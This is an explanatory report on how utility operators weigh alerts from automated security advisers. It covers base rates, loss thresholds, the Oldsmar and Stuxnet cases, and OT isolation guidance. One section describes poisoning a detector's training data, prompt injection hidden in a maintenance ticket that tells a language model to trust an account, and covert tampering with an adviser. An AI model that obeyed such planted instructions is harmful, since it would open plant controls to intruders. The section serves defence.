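The earlier attack raised the gas pressure inside the centrifuges. Stuxnet took over the controllers that ran the plant's protective valves, recorded 21 seconds of normal sensor values and played them back in a loop. It then closed valves so that gas kept flowing in but could not get out. The recorded values went to the control-room screens, any software alarms and the plant's own control program, which kept running but no longer affected the valves. Separate pressure controllers should have released the excess gas. Langner thinks, with some uncertainty, that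 Stuxnet changed their calibration so that they treated any pressure as normal.

*Stuxnet 0.5*, a separate analysis by McDonald, O Murchu and colleagues at the security company Symantec, reports the same method. The code records the inputs, builds false ones from them and replays the false ones while it closes the valves.

During such an attack, every screen in the control room would have shown the same normal readings. An anomaly detector fed by the same controllers would probably have missed the attack too, because the readings were typical but had been recorded earlier. A gauge with its own connection to the pipe would have shown the pressure rising.

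Langner found that the later attack, which changed the speed of the centrifuges, used a cruder method than the replay that popular accounts often attribute to it. The attack suspended the normal control program, so the controller's memory kept the speeds from before the attack, and any display reading that memory would have shown them. The speed is normally constant, so a frozen number would have looked right. The centrifuges went from 63,000 revolutions per minute to 84,600 for a quarter of an hour. About a month later they slowed almost to a stop and sped up again. Langner argues that experienced staff could have heard these changes if they had taken off their ear protection.

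How much damage Stuxnet did remains unclear, and the code cannot show how well the plant's staff would have coped with either attack. It does show that false normal readings are technically possible. The FBI's advisory describes a campaign in the United States that began by March 2026 and was continuing in July. Iranian-affiliated attackers reached industrial controllers through the internet at water, energy and government sites. They altered data on operators' displays and disabled shutdown and alarm logic, so equipment could become unsafe without warning. The absence of alarms is therefore weak evidence that a site with an exposed controller is operating safely.

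### How likely an attack is after an alert

When intrusions are rare, most alerts will be false, and a short calculation shows how many. Let *b* be the base rate, here the share of remote sessions that are malicious. Let *d* be the share of malicious sessions that the detector flags, and *f* the share of harmless sessions that it flags by mistake. By Bayes' theorem, the chance that a flagged session is malicious is

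*bd* / (*bd* + (1 − *b*)*f*).

Suppose one session in 1,000 is malicious, and the detector catches 95% of malicious sessions and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. The table applies these rates to 100,000 sessions. The right-hand column repeats the calculation for a known campaign against similar utilities, assuming one session in 100 is malicious.

| Per 100,000 sessions | Ordinary period | Known campaign |
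|---|---|---|
| Malicious sessions | 100 | 1,000 |
| Malicious sessions flagged (95%) | 95 | 950 |
| Harmless sessions | 99,900 | 99,000 |
| Harmless sessions flagged (1%) | 999 | 990 |
| Total alerts | 1,094 | 1,940 |
| Chance that an alert means an attack | 95 / 1,094 = 8.7% | 950 / 1,940 = 49% |

The detector is the same in both columns. An identical alert goes from probably false to about even because attacks have become more common.

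An 8.7% chance that a flagged session is malicious is still 87 times the chance for a session picked at random. Whether it justifies cutting access depends on how much harm would come from blocking a legitimate user or leaving an intruder connected. The 8.7% figure is also too high for many sites because it assumes that one session in 1,000 is malicious. At a utility with 20 remote sessions a day, that would mean an intrusion about every seven weeks. If the true rate is one in 10,000, the chance after an alert falls to about 0.9%.

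A utility has reason to use the higher base rate when a campaign targets equipment like its own. In its advisory, the FBI names controllers from Rockwell Automation, Schneider Electric and Siemens, and warns that any make exposed to the internet may be at risk. A utility with such a controller online should raise its estimate more than one without. The tenfold increase in the table is only an illustration, because nobody can work out the right multiple from an advisory.

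A storm, unlike an attack campaign, lowers the chance that an alert means an attack. If unusual logins during the storm raise the false-alarm rate from 1% to 5%, an alert means an attack only 1.9% of the time in the ordinary period and 16% of the time during the campaign. An operator facing both can't assume that the two effects cancel out.

In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), Axelsson applied this reasoning to computer security. He imagined a small office network that produces a million log records a day, with two intrusions that each affect ten records, so only 20 records in a million are malicious. For two-thirds of its alarms to be real, even a detector that catches all 20 can wrongly flag no more than about one harmless record in 100,000. Axelsson took research on plant operators to suggest that most would have lost faith in a device by the time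 half its alarms were false.

Axelsson's example also shows why a utility should ask what a vendor's percentage refers to. A false-alarm rate of 1% could be manageable if it refers to sessions, but 1% of log records would give his small office about 10,000 false alarms a day. The designers of Cincinnati's warning system also had to limit false alarms. *Optimizing alert occurrence in the Cincinnati contamination warning system* reports that by the last six months of a two-year evaluation, they had reduced the alerts that needed investigating to about one a day.

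Independent evidence can greatly change the estimate. Suppose the contractor doesn't answer the phone, but according to the station's log, the flagged session has restarted the pumps promptly after every trip. The utility's engineers guess that nine in ten harmless sessions would look like this on such a night, but only one in 50 malicious ones. Of the 95 malicious sessions flagged in the ordinary period, about two would fit the pattern, along with about 899 of the 999 harmless ones. The chance of an attack falls from 8.7% to about 0.2%.

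The operator must not count the same evidence twice. If the detector flagged the session because its address was unfamiliar, the address is not further evidence of an intrusion. An intruder who has studied the contractor's routine could also imitate it, which would make the restart log much less reassuring than these invented figures suggest.

### Oldsmar, 2021

A widely reported incident at a water plant in Oldsmar, Florida, shows that an operator may be able to learn little about a remote session, even long afterwards. An operator noticed the problem by watching the screen, without any recommendation from software.

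The water treatment plant in Oldsmar, a city of nearly 15,000 people, allowed authorised staff to connect remotely to deal with faults. According to the Pinellas County Sheriff’s Office, in *Detectives Investigate Computer Software Intrusion at Oldsmar’s Water Treatment Plant* (2021), someone connected at about 8 a.m. on Friday 5 February. The session was brief and caused no concern because supervisors regularly checked the system remotely.

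At about 1:30 p.m. an operator saw a remote user open several functions on the screen. One controlled the dose of sodium hydroxide, or lye, a caustic chemical the plant used to control acidity and remove metals. ASCE's *Cyberattack on Florida water treatment facility should prompt security assessments* (2021) reports that the user raised the setting from about 100 parts per million to 11,100. The session lasted three to five minutes. The operator immediately restored the correct setting, and the city then blocked further remote access and called the sheriff.

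Officials said the public had never been in danger, because other safeguards remained. The city manager, Al Braithwaite, told reporters that the plant had "pH alarms throughout the system" (Connecticut Public, 2021). The sheriff said the water would also have taken 24 to 36 hours to reach the supply system, according to a statement quoted in FOX 13 News' *'Hack' of Oldsmar water plant reported two years ago*. These assurances are plausible, but they were not tested that day, because staff corrected the dose before the control software detected the change and raised an alarm, according to CISA's *Compromise of U.S. Water Treatment Facility*.

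Someone who has taken over the control system may also be able to interfere with alarms that run through it. In the same advisory, the agencies recommend physical limits that no remote user can change, such as a chemical pump or tank too small to deliver a dangerous dose.

Doubts about the intruder became public in 2023. The FBI told CyberScoop, for its article *Did someone really hack into the Oldsmar, Florida, water treatment plant?*, that it had not been able to confirm a targeted intrusion. Braithwaite, by then the former city manager, called the incident a "non-event". He said that the FBI had found no evidence of outside access and that the employee praised for catching the change had probably caused it. ABC Action News' *FBI and former city manager say Oldsmar cyberattack never happened* attributes that conclusion to both of them, but the FBI said only that it could not confirm an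 intrusion. The sheriff's office said that its case was still open.

The Water Information Sharing and Analysis Center, which circulates security information among utilities, had earlier suggested that an authorised user might have made a typing error. Someone who meant to change 100 to 111 but left the two zeros in place would have entered 11100. This explanation fits both the reported figure and the operator's account of watching a remote user at work. Braithwaite's version conflicts with that account because it attributes the change to the operator, who is the main witness. The public evidence doesn't settle which explanation is right.

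The Oldsmar operator was right to restore the old setting, because a dose of 11,100 parts per million was wrong whether an intruder, a supervisor or the operator had entered it. The 8 a.m. session was harder to judge. Most remote sessions at the plant were harmless, so the operator's assumption that this one was too was reasonable, but a call to the supervisor could have checked it in a minute or two. No public account establishes who was connected that morning. This kind of uncertainty also affects estimates of the base rate, which people make partly by counting incidents like Oldsmar.

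### Signs that the adviser itself has failed

The checks so far are for software that is working normally. CISA and its partners list several ways an AI system in OT can fail, including drift, poor data, invented information and tampering. The signs in this table follow from how each failure works, not from trials with operators.

| Failure | Sign an operator could see | Quick check |
|---|---|---|
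| Drift | The same harmless alert keeps returning, often since a change at the plant | Compare the number of alerts before and after the change |
| Missing data | Readings are blank or frozen, or the advice ignores a station known to be offline | Find out which stations and times the advice covers |
| Invented facts | The advice mentions a valve, log entry or procedure that nobody recognises | Open the record it cites |
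| Tampering | The advice changes abruptly, or would disable a protection or widen access | Compare it with a source that the adviser cannot read or alter |

Drift, the loss of accuracy as a plant changes, can start with routine maintenance. If the utility replaces a pump, the new one may draw a different amount of power, and the detector may flag it as suspicious every time it starts. Operators can't recognise this problem from one alert, but they can from a shift log if they record which alerts proved harmless. Drift can also make a detector miss real attacks. Operators are unlikely to notice this from the control room, so engineers have to run test cases to look for it.

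Missing data can be hard to spot. A language model may write a confident summary of nine stations without mentioning that the tenth stopped reporting an hour ago. On a trend display, a perfectly flat line is suspicious only if the quantity normally varies, as the flow in a busy main does. The frozen speeds at Natanz would have looked normal because those speeds usually stay constant. Somebody looking closely might notice that a replayed recording repeats exactly, if the display covers a short enough period.

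Suppose a language model cites a maintenance log entry showing that a contractor logged off at midnight. The operator can open the log and check in seconds. If the entry isn't there, the operator should set aside any part of the advice that depended on it. Asking the model whether it is sure is a poor substitute for checking the log, because the answer would come from the same model that made the error.

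Tampering can happen long before the emergency. An attacker may poison the training data so that malicious traffic looks ordinary, and Axelsson noted that an attacker could gradually teach a self-learning detector to accept such activity. Attackers can also use prompt injection, hiding instructions in text that a language model will read. For example, a maintenance ticket might contain an instruction to treat a certain account as trusted. An operator might notice that the advice changed just after the ticket arrived, or that it repeats the ticket's wording.

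Careful tampering may leave no visible sign. At one site in the 2026 campaign, the FBI found that attackers had loaded a controller with a program that kept its ordinary functions but overrode the instructions for staying within safe limits. Someone watching routine operation could easily have missed the change. An attacker could alter an automated adviser in a similar way, leaving its everyday advice sound and changing only its response to one account.

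A fault in the adviser does not show that the login is harmless. If a faulty detector flags harmless and malicious sessions equally often, its alert carries no information, and the chance of an attack returns to the base rate, which is one in 1,000 in the ordinary example and one in 100 during the campaign. Signs of tampering should raise the operator's estimate above the base rate, because they suggest an attacker is already at work.

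## Weighing the recommendation against what the operator knows

In the ordinary-period example, 8.7% of alerts indicate an attack. To decide whether that justifies cutting remote access, the operator has to consider both that probability and the harm that would result from cutting access when there is no attack or leaving it open during one.

### The threshold for isolating

Let *p* be the probability that the alert means an attack, *K* the loss from isolating when there is no attack, *L*₁ the loss from an attack without isolation, and *L*₂ the loss from an attack with isolation. An operator who isolates can expect an average loss of

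*pL*₂ + (1 − *p*)*K*,

and one who leaves the connection open can expect *pL*₁. Isolating is better when *pL*₁ is the larger amount, which rearranges to

*p* > *K* / (*K* + *L*₁ − *L*₂).

The difference *L*₁ − *L*₂ is the harm that isolation would prevent. Only the ratios between the losses matter, so a utility can measure the losses in any unit as long as it uses the same one throughout.

On a calm night, a needless isolation might only postpone some maintenance, so let *K* = 1. Let *L*₁ = 50, and let *L*₂ = 5 because an intruder may do some damage before the connection closes. The threshold is then 1/46, or about 2.2%. The 8.7% probability that the alert is real is well above this, so the operator should isolate, even though the alert is probably false.

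Suppose the maintenance calendar, which the detector doesn't read, shows a contractor booked for that hour, and that such a booking is ten times more likely when the alarm is false than when there is an attack. Without the calendar, the operator would expect 95 attacks for every 999 false alarms. The booking reduces the 95 to 9.5, so the probability of an attack falls to about 0.9%. The operator should therefore leave the connection open but phone the contractor, because a call takes little effort and 0.9% is still nine times the rate of attacks among remote sessions in general.

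A needless isolation does more harm during a storm because it could leave a district without water. If *K* rises to 10 to reflect this, the threshold for isolation rises to 10/55, or about 18%. The alert's 8.7% probability is then too low to justify isolation, even without a booking.

### How much depends on the guesses

Nobody can measure these losses precisely, and modest changes can reverse the decision.

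| Assumptions | Threshold | Response to an 8.7% alert |
|---|---|---|
| Calm night: *K* = 1, *L*₁ = 50, *L*₂ = 5 | 2.2% | Isolate |
| Calm night, but isolation would come too late to prevent most of the harm: *L*₂ = 40 | 9.1% | Leave open, narrowly |
| Storm: *K* = 10 | 18% | Leave open |
| Storm that also doubles the harm from an attack: *K* = 10, *L*₁ = 100 | 9.5% | Leave open, narrowly |
| Storm that quadruples the harm from an attack: *K* = 10, *L*₁ = 200 | 4.9% | Isolate |

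An operator who thinks only about the pumps will notice that the storm has raised *K* and may forget that it has probably raised *L*₁ too. Isolating also stops the contractor from restarting the pumps when the attack is real, so the extra nine units belong in *L*₂ as well. Adding them in the plain storm case raises the threshold from 18% to 22%.

A change in the probability can reverse the decision just as easily. If a booked session were only four times as likely in a false alarm as in an attack, the chance of an attack would be 2.3%, and the operator on the calm night should isolate.

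Attackers can also weaken the evidence by timing their attacks. Suppose that 60% of false alarms fall in booked slots but only 6% of attacks do, which gives the tenfold ratio. If one attacker in ten then gets hold of the calendar and waits for a booked slot, about 15% of attacks will fall in one. The chance of an attack during a booked session rises from 0.9% to 2.4%, again just above the calm-night threshold. The calendar should therefore have some protection, since even a few attackers who use it can weaken the evidence for every alarm in a booked slot.

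An attacker might also choose a storm because the control room is busy. In the earlier storm example, extra false alarms reduced the chance that an alarm signalled a real attack from 8.7% to 1.9%. If attacks were also five times as common during storms, the chance would return to 8.7%. An operator cannot know during the storm how much more common attacks are.

With inputs this rough, the calculation is most useful for checking whether a guess affects the decision. A 49% alert during a known campaign is above every threshold in the table, and a 0.9% alert is below them all, so neither needs much debate about the losses. At 8.7%, the decision depends on how the storm affects *K* and *L*₁. Engineers can estimate those effects for each station in advance, and they will do it better then than during an emergency.

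### When local knowledge should change the decision

In the 1950s the American psychologist Paul Meehl described a formula that predicts whether a professor will go to the cinema on a given evening. The formula gives a high probability, but the professor has just broken a leg. Anyone who knows about the leg should disregard the formula, however accurate it usually is.

The *broken leg* has become the standard example of a justified exception. It is specific, recent, checkable and absent from the software's data, and an operator can look for the same four features in a piece of local knowledge.

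The base rate and the false-alarm rate already reflect general knowledge such as "contractors are always logging in at night". A booking for one named contractor at one station between two and four o'clock gives the operator evidence about this particular session. The booking also has to be recent, since one made last week may no longer hold because of the storm.

A fact is checkable if someone else could find out whether it is true before the deadline, for instance by phoning the contractor. An experienced operator's sense that a session "looks normal" may be right, but a colleague cannot check it.

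If the detector reads the maintenance calendar and flagged the session anyway, the 8.7% may already account for the booking. Operators can apply this test only if they know what the detector reads, so the utility should keep a list of the detector's data sources where the shift can find it.

A fact can have all four features and still have little to do with who is logged in. The flooded road, for example, may explain an unfamiliar address, but it mainly affects *K*, because nobody can drive to the station and restart the pumps by hand. The booking, by contrast, changes *p*. An operator who says "the road is flooded, so it must be the contractor" is treating a good reason to fear disconnection as evidence that the login is harmless.

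Counting one fact twice can also reverse a decision. Suppose the calendar shows the booking and an email from the contractor confirms it. Both come from the same arrangement, so an intruder who knew about one would probably know about the other. During the known campaign, with 950 attacks for every 990 false alarms, reducing the odds of an attack tenfold leaves a probability of 8.8%, which is still enough to justify isolation on a calm night. An operator who applies the reduction twice gets about 1% and leaves the connection open.

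A person working with an AI can make the same mistake. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) models someone who treats their own evidence and the AI's as independent when the two overlap. The model measures each source by its precision. Suppose there are two sources, each twice as precise as the person's starting estimate, and the average squared error of that estimate is 1. By the model's formula, one source reduces the error to 0.33, and two independent sources reduce it to 0.20. If the second source repeats the first and the person doesn't realise it, the error is 0.36, so the person would have done better to ignore the second source.

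### Research on private information

Researchers use the term *private information* for what a person knows and an algorithm doesn't. Most of the experiments on it come from retail forecasting, medicine and education, so their percentages don't carry over to control rooms. But operators face the same problem of deciding how far to depart from advice that is usually good.

In *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong showed people online an algorithm's predictions and asked them to predict demand for 20 products. The researchers expected participants to average their own prediction with the algorithm's, giving the algorithm the same weight whether or not they knew something useful. Participants tended to do this, which raised their prediction errors by 20% to 61%. They followed the algorithm too closely when their private information was valuable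 and not closely enough when it wasn't.

Two remedies helped. Showing participants which inputs the algorithm used, without explaining how it combined them, reduced errors by 25%. In another experiment, steering people away from averaging and towards using only their private information to decide how far to depart from the algorithm reduced errors by 34%. *Eliciting Human Judgment for Prediction Algorithms* supports a similar change with a proof that, in simplified models, people's random errors do less harm when they estimate how much the algorithm should adjust for information it doesn't use than when they make their own full forecast.

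The question for an operator should therefore be "What do you know that the software doesn't, and how much should it change the answer?" This focuses the operator on the contractor and the pumps, whereas "Do you think this is an attack?" invites a second opinion on the login records, which the software has already analysed. If the operator has no additional information, the software's estimate should stand.

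People can be less accurate than software on average and still have something to add. *Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2023) tested this on doctors' decisions about whether to admit 3,617 emergency patients with bleeding in the digestive tract. A standard risk score based on nine patient characteristics can help with these decisions. The doctors were right 55% of the time. Admitting everyone with a score above 2 would have been right 66% of the time, and a cut-off of 7 would have raised that to 79%.

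The researchers tested whether the doctors knew anything beyond the nine characteristics by pairing patients who were identical on all nine and swapping the doctors' decisions within each pair. If the doctors had no extra information, a swap should help about as often as it hurts. In 1,000 pairs, swapping made the decisions worse in 42 cases and better in two. The doctors evidently knew something useful that the score leaves out, perhaps that a patient was taking blood thinners.

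The accuracy figures also have to be read alongside the harm that errors cause. The cut-off of 7 was the most accurate, but under it 27% of the patients who went on to have a serious outcome would have been sent home, whereas the doctors missed about 1%. The doctors admitted many people who could safely have gone home, just as the calm-night operator isolates on an alert that is probably false.

A second study, *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction* (Alur, Raghavan and Shah, 2024), gives an idea of how strong expert judgement can be. It compared how well eight leading algorithms and three radiologists detected partly or fully collapsed lungs in 500 chest X-rays. The radiologists did no better overall. But on the 148 images where all eight algorithms reported a collapse, they did better than every algorithm because they recognised some of the healthy lungs. The first radiologist correctly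 cleared 43% of the healthy lungs and wrongly cleared 16% of the collapsed ones.

That radiologist's "no" was therefore about 2.7 times as likely for a healthy lung as for a collapsed one, and the other two had ratios of about 1.7 and 2.9. In the calm-night example, the operator should leave the connection open only if their local knowledge is at least 4.3 times as likely in a false alarm as in an attack. A judgement as good as the first radiologist's would reduce the 8.7% to 3.4%, which isn't enough. The comparison is only for scale, but it suggests that an expert's overall impression should count for less than a confirmed booking.

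Judgement is harder to test when people act on it. In *Discretion in the Loop*, Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues (2025) applied a version of the swapping test to advisers at Georgia State University who received software alerts about struggling students. They estimated that two in three of the advisers' interventions plausibly drew on information the software didn't have, such as students' money troubles. They also proved that such records cannot establish that the advisers' choices were expert, because nobody observes what would have happened otherwise. Utilities have the same problem. If an operator cuts off an intruder before any harm occurs, the log may look just like one from a false alarm.

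### Deferring to the operator or to the system

One good reason to defer to the operator is that the decision depends on both *p* and *K*, and the detector estimates at most *p*. The person running the pumps is usually the first to know that a disconnection has become dangerous. Operators also notice when conditions differ from any the software has handled, although they may need help with this. In an experiment reported in *Warnings and Endorsements*, warnings about unusual cases, combined with endorsements of the AI, brought people's predictions 49% closer to the best available ones.

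However, experts tend to see too many exceptions that seem to justify overriding a formula. Dawes, Faust and Meehl argued in *Clinical versus actuarial judgment* (1989) that when clinicians can override a formula freely, they do so wrongly more often than rightly. An operator's estimate of *K* can also be biased, because a district without water produces phone calls within minutes, while a quiet intruder produces none. Engineers can also enter some of the operator's knowledge in advance, as with the storm list in the sample authority rule. An AI adviser connected to the maintenance calendar and road reports would need less correction than one that reads only login records.

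The argument for deferring to a well-tested system starts with its record. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove et al., 2000) combined 136 studies and found that formulas and statistical rules were on average about 10% more accurate than expert judgement. Such rules also give the same answer at the end of a night shift as at the start. Combining a person with a machine can lose some of this advantage. A working paper by Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Against human-AI collaboration* (2023), found that radiologists working with AI gave the AI's information too little weight and ignored its overlap with their own. Unless someone could correct those mistakes, it was usually best to give each case to either a radiologist or the AI, and rarely to both.

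The "well-tested" condition is hard for an intrusion detector to meet, though. A utility with 20 remote sessions a day has about 7,300 a year, which is plenty for measuring false alarms. But if one session in 10,000 is malicious, the utility will face a real attack less than once a year on average, so its detection rate has to come from simulations or other companies' data, which may not reflect conditions during a storm at this site. The emergency-room study is also a reason not to choose between person and machine on average accuracy alone, because the less accurate of the two may have the information that matters.

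A reasonable policy starts with the software's probability, adjusted for known campaigns, and with losses that the utility has written down beforehand. The operator can change either the probability or the losses by naming a fact that passes the four tests. Without such a fact, the operator should follow the threshold, even if the recommendation feels wrong. Under this policy, operators defer to the software more than many of them would like, but they can also refuse a recommendation on a quiet night at a site where attacks are so rare that the alert never reaches the threshold.

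Fear of blame can distort the policy in either direction. *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (2022) models a decision-maker who feels an extra loss after a mistake made against the machine's advice. If an operator dreads that blame as much as the attack itself, *L*₁ effectively doubles to 100 and the calm-night threshold falls from 2.2% to about 1%, so the operator will cut off contractors whom the utility would have wanted to leave connected. If managers mostly complain about lost water pressure, the operator's private *K* will rise and the distortion will run the other way.

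### Choices between yes and no

The threshold compares full isolation with doing nothing, but an operator usually has other choices. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) lists correcting an output, halting a process, flagging a case and escalating a decision among the ways to intervene in an AI system's work.

Partly accepting the recommendation is often the best option. The operator might limit the flagged account to the one station where the contractor is working, instead of cutting all remote access. Suppose this causes a loss of only 0.2 if the session is harmless, but reduces the loss from an attack only to 10, because the intruder may have another way in. The table gives the average loss from each choice on a calm night.

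| Chance of an attack | Do nothing | Limit the account | Cut all remote access |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9% | 0.47 | 0.29 | 1.04 |
| 8.7% | 4.3 | 1.1 | 1.3 |
| 49% | 24.5 | 5.0 | 3.0 |

Limiting the account is the best choice in the first two rows, including the 8.7% alert, where full isolation looked right when the only alternative was doing nothing. Full isolation becomes the best choice above about 14%. This assumes that the control system can restrict one account quickly and that the intruder does not have several passwords. If the intruder does, the loss from an attack will be much closer to 50 than to 10.

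A reversible step, such as briefly cutting access while somebody phones the contractor, works by reducing *K*, provided the utility has practised reconnecting. If reconnecting requires a technician at the station, the operator should treat the step as a full isolation, regardless of how the system labels it.

A second opinion is most useful when the dispute is about facts. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, compared two ways of combining people with AI, using more than 41,000 human judgements on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting deepfakes. In the first, a person saw the AI's advice and then decided. In the second, a person and the AI judged separately, and another person who had not seen the AI's advice settled any disagreement. The second was 4.45 percentage points more accurate, but it needed the extra person in 22% to 49% of cases, depending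 on the task.

The gain came from cases where the AI was right. When the AI correctly disagreed with the first person, the tie-breaker sided with it 71% of the time, while people who received its advice adopted it only 34% of the time. When the AI was wrong, the tie-breaker rejected its answer 47% of the time, compared with 80% for people who received its advice. By these figures, a tie-breaker reduces errors only if the AI is right in at least about half of the disagreements. An intrusion alert that is right 8.7% of the time is far below that. A second opinion could still be worthwhile on a calm night, because a missed attack does much more harm than a needless isolation, but that argument is weaker in a storm.

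Whoever gives the second opinion should look at the login records before hearing what the software or the first operator concluded. A small utility with one person on shift would probably need to arrange for a neighbouring utility or a security contractor to take calls at night.

Escalation suits disagreements about which loss would be worse. Suppose the operator and the security analyst agree that the chance of an attack is about 9% but disagree about whether an hour without water matters more than the risk to the pumps. Reading the logs again won't settle this, but a duty manager who knows which hospital the affected water main supplies can decide.

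### When a delay is worth its cost

If the operator would otherwise leave the connection open, gathering evidence does not delay the response. The operator should make the call whenever someone has time.

Waiting has a price when the operator would otherwise isolate at once. Let *q* be the chance that a real intruder does the damage before the check is finished, and *r* the chance that the check clears a harmless session. Assume that the check never clears a real intruder, and that the operator isolates if it gives no clear answer. Waiting saves *K* whenever it clears a harmless session, and it costs *L*₁ − *L*₂ whenever an intruder strikes first. It is worthwhile when

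(1 − *p*)*rK* > *pq*(*L*₁ − *L*₂).

Suppose the contractor answers the phone seven times in ten. With the 8.7% alert and the calm-night losses, waiting ten minutes is worthwhile if the chance that an intruder strikes in that time is below about 16%. During the known campaign the limit falls to about 1.6%, so the operator should normally isolate first and phone afterwards. A storm that raises *K* to 10 brings the limit during the campaign back to about 16%.

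The operator won't know *q* exactly. The utility's engineers guessed earlier that a newly arrived intruder would need at least 40 minutes to cause harm, so for a ten-minute wait *q* is roughly the share of intruders who have already learned the system. If that share is one in ten, waiting is justified on the calm night but not during the campaign.

Most operators won't solve an inequality during an emergency, so engineers can turn it into a rule. The operator may wait only for a named piece of evidence that could change the decision, and only until a fixed time. "Wait until 2:25 for the contractor to call back, then cut access" follows the rule, while "let's see how it develops" names neither the evidence nor a deadline. When the time runs out, the operator takes the action agreed at the start. The operator may wait again only for a new piece of evidence, because otherwise the delay becomes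 a rejection of the recommendation that nobody decided to make.

The rule also has to allow the operator to wait. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports that people were less willing to suspend judgement once they had seen AI advice, even when the advice was wrong. Paying them for accuracy made them somewhat more willing, but not as willing as people who had received no advice. A screen that offers only "accept" and "reject" will probably make operators even less willing to wait. A "wait" button could start the clock and record what the operator is waiting for.

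## Disconnecting, shutting down or patching during a cyberattack

Limiting one account was the best response to the calm-night alert, but an intruder with several passwords would get around that limit. The operator would then need stronger measures, short of cutting every link at once. In late July 2026, Australian, US and other agencies published guidance on preparing such measures. The Australian Signals Directorate's *CI Fortify* includes a five-step plan for a fictional electricity transmission company. The plan starts with people working from home and ends with complete isolation.

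### Five steps to complete isolation

The guidance lists the actions but not the benefits and drawbacks of each. The table adds these, based on how such networks usually work.

| Step | Protection gained | Service or visibility lost | What the operator must know first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. End remote workers' access to OT | An outsider with a stolen password loses the route that staff use | Engineers and contractors at home can't diagnose or restart equipment | Who is connected now, and what stops without them |
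| 2. End remote access from the company's own premises | An intruder on an office computer can't log in to control equipment | Engineers must go to the control room or the site | Whether enough people can reach a local console |
| 3. Cut all links between OT and other networks | Malware in the office loses its routes into OT | Live data for billing, planning and maintenance, and any security monitoring done from outside OT | Which control functions rely on office servers |
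| 4. Cut lower-priority links to other organisations' OT | A break-in at a neighbour can't spread along those links | Some of the neighbours' readings, and their view of this company's | Which links somebody needs to keep the grid stable |
| 5. Isolate OT completely | No known network path leads into the vital systems | Data exchange with the grid operator, outside time signals and remote help from vendors | How long the sites can run alone, and whom they must keep supplying |

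Step 1 is the recommendation from the storm case, where it may do more immediate harm than step 2 or 3. It may do little harm to the fictitious company, because other staff can do the work on site. A utility therefore has to rank the steps by harm for its own sites.

Step 3 can also cut off the automated adviser. If the detector or language model runs on an office server or in a cloud service, it stops receiving data once the operator follows its advice to isolate the plant. The operator should save its latest findings before disconnecting, and shouldn't take a lack of alerts afterwards as a sign that the plant is safe.

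At step 5 the transmission company loses its data link to the independent system operator, which balances supply and demand across the region. The two control rooms then have to exchange readings and instructions by phone. The guidance advises companies to work through such dependencies with their neighbours beforehand.

Complete isolation is the plan's target, and CISA (2026) called physical isolation the most risk-effective solution when it announced the guidance. But WaterISAC's *CISA, Partners Publish OT Isolation Guidance* (2026) warns that many utilities can't achieve it at every site. If a water utility reaches its pump stations through a mobile phone network, isolating them would cut them off from its own control room. For such networks, the guidance recommends strong encryption by a dedicated device at the utility's end of each link, so that the carrier's equipment can't read or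 alter the messages it passes on. Encryption keeps intruders out of the link, but it doesn't keep a station connected when the nearest phone mast loses power.

### Triggers set in advance

The guidance tells companies to define the trigger for each step in advance and tie it to their incident response plan. It gives no sample triggers. A utility might choose these:

- for step 1, an official warning of attacks on its make of controller,
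- for step 3, ransomware on any office computer,
- for step 5, a command to a pump or breaker that nobody on shift sent.

Two people could agree that each of these events has happened. "A serious threat" would be a poor trigger because the staff on shift would have to argue about what it means. The later steps also need stronger evidence because they would do more harm in a false alarm, so the threshold formula requires a higher probability of attack.

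The plan should let operators skip steps. If an intruder is already opening breakers, working through the list in order would give them more time. The plan should also list the conditions for reconnecting sites, because otherwise a cautious manager may keep them isolated long after the danger has passed.

### Dependencies that appear after disconnection

Operational technology often depends on services that run elsewhere, and staff may not notice this dependence until the services are gone. The guidance lists many of these services, including systems that check identities, translate computer names into addresses, issue digital certificates and set clocks.

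If a control-room computer checks passwords against a server on the office network, people already logged in may be able to keep working after step 3, but the next shift won't be able to log in. Clock problems develop more slowly. Without an outside time signal, device clocks drift apart, so their logs no longer show which breaker opened first. Some login systems also reject logins from a computer whose clock is more than a few minutes off.

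Other dependencies are physical. A control server may share a machine with office software, or the only backups of the controllers' programs may be on office storage. The guidance also warns against letting anyone control backup generators from a less critical network.

Some failures take hours or days to appear, so a ten-minute test would miss them. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends periodically testing the isolation of all vital systems, because testing only one may not reveal its dependence on others. It also recommends keeping a printed copy of the plan, which staff can read if isolation cuts off their access to the document server.

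### Running while isolated

CISA wants companies to be able to run safely in isolation for weeks or months, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Urges Critical Infrastructure Providers to Make Plans to Remain Operational*. Isolation that long creates its own security problems. Systems miss patches, and outside experts can no longer monitor them. Staff carry files in on USB sticks, and the machine that scans those sticks for malware may be missing updates too. In a widespread emergency, utilities also compete for the same repair firms, fuel and treatment chemicals.

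An intruder may have left malicious software inside a network before the operator isolates it. Duncan Greatwood, who heads the security company Xage, told Infosecurity Magazine that isolation is not enough for an organisation without controls inside its network. Xage sells such controls, but the objection is sound. Isolation stops a person sending commands from outside, but not a program like Stuxnet, which carried its instructions with it.

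Somebody also has to check that the network remains isolated. The guidance recommends inspecting the routes that network devices use and regularly testing whether one network can reach the other. An engineer who plugs in a mobile modem for one urgent job can undo the isolation.

Some utilities can keep some data flowing with a data diode, a device that lets data travel in only one direction. The control room could then send readings out without letting commands in. Experts need to install the diode, because many programs wait for a reply to each message and may fail when none comes.

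### Colonial Pipeline, 2021

The published record does not show an operator weighing a recommendation from security software in any of the next three cases. The cases are evidence of the drawbacks of stopping, disconnecting and running systems manually, which an operator needs to know whether the advice comes from software or a person.

Colonial Pipeline carries petrol, diesel and jet fuel from the US Gulf Coast to New York Harbor. Just before 5 a.m. on 7 May 2021, an employee found a ransom note on a computer in the office network. The company's chief executive told a House committee that the employee alerted the operations supervisor in the control centre, who ordered a halt (Blount, 2021, *Testimony of Joseph Blount*). Staff began shutting down the pipeline at about 5:55 and had stopped all 5,500 miles of it by 6:10.

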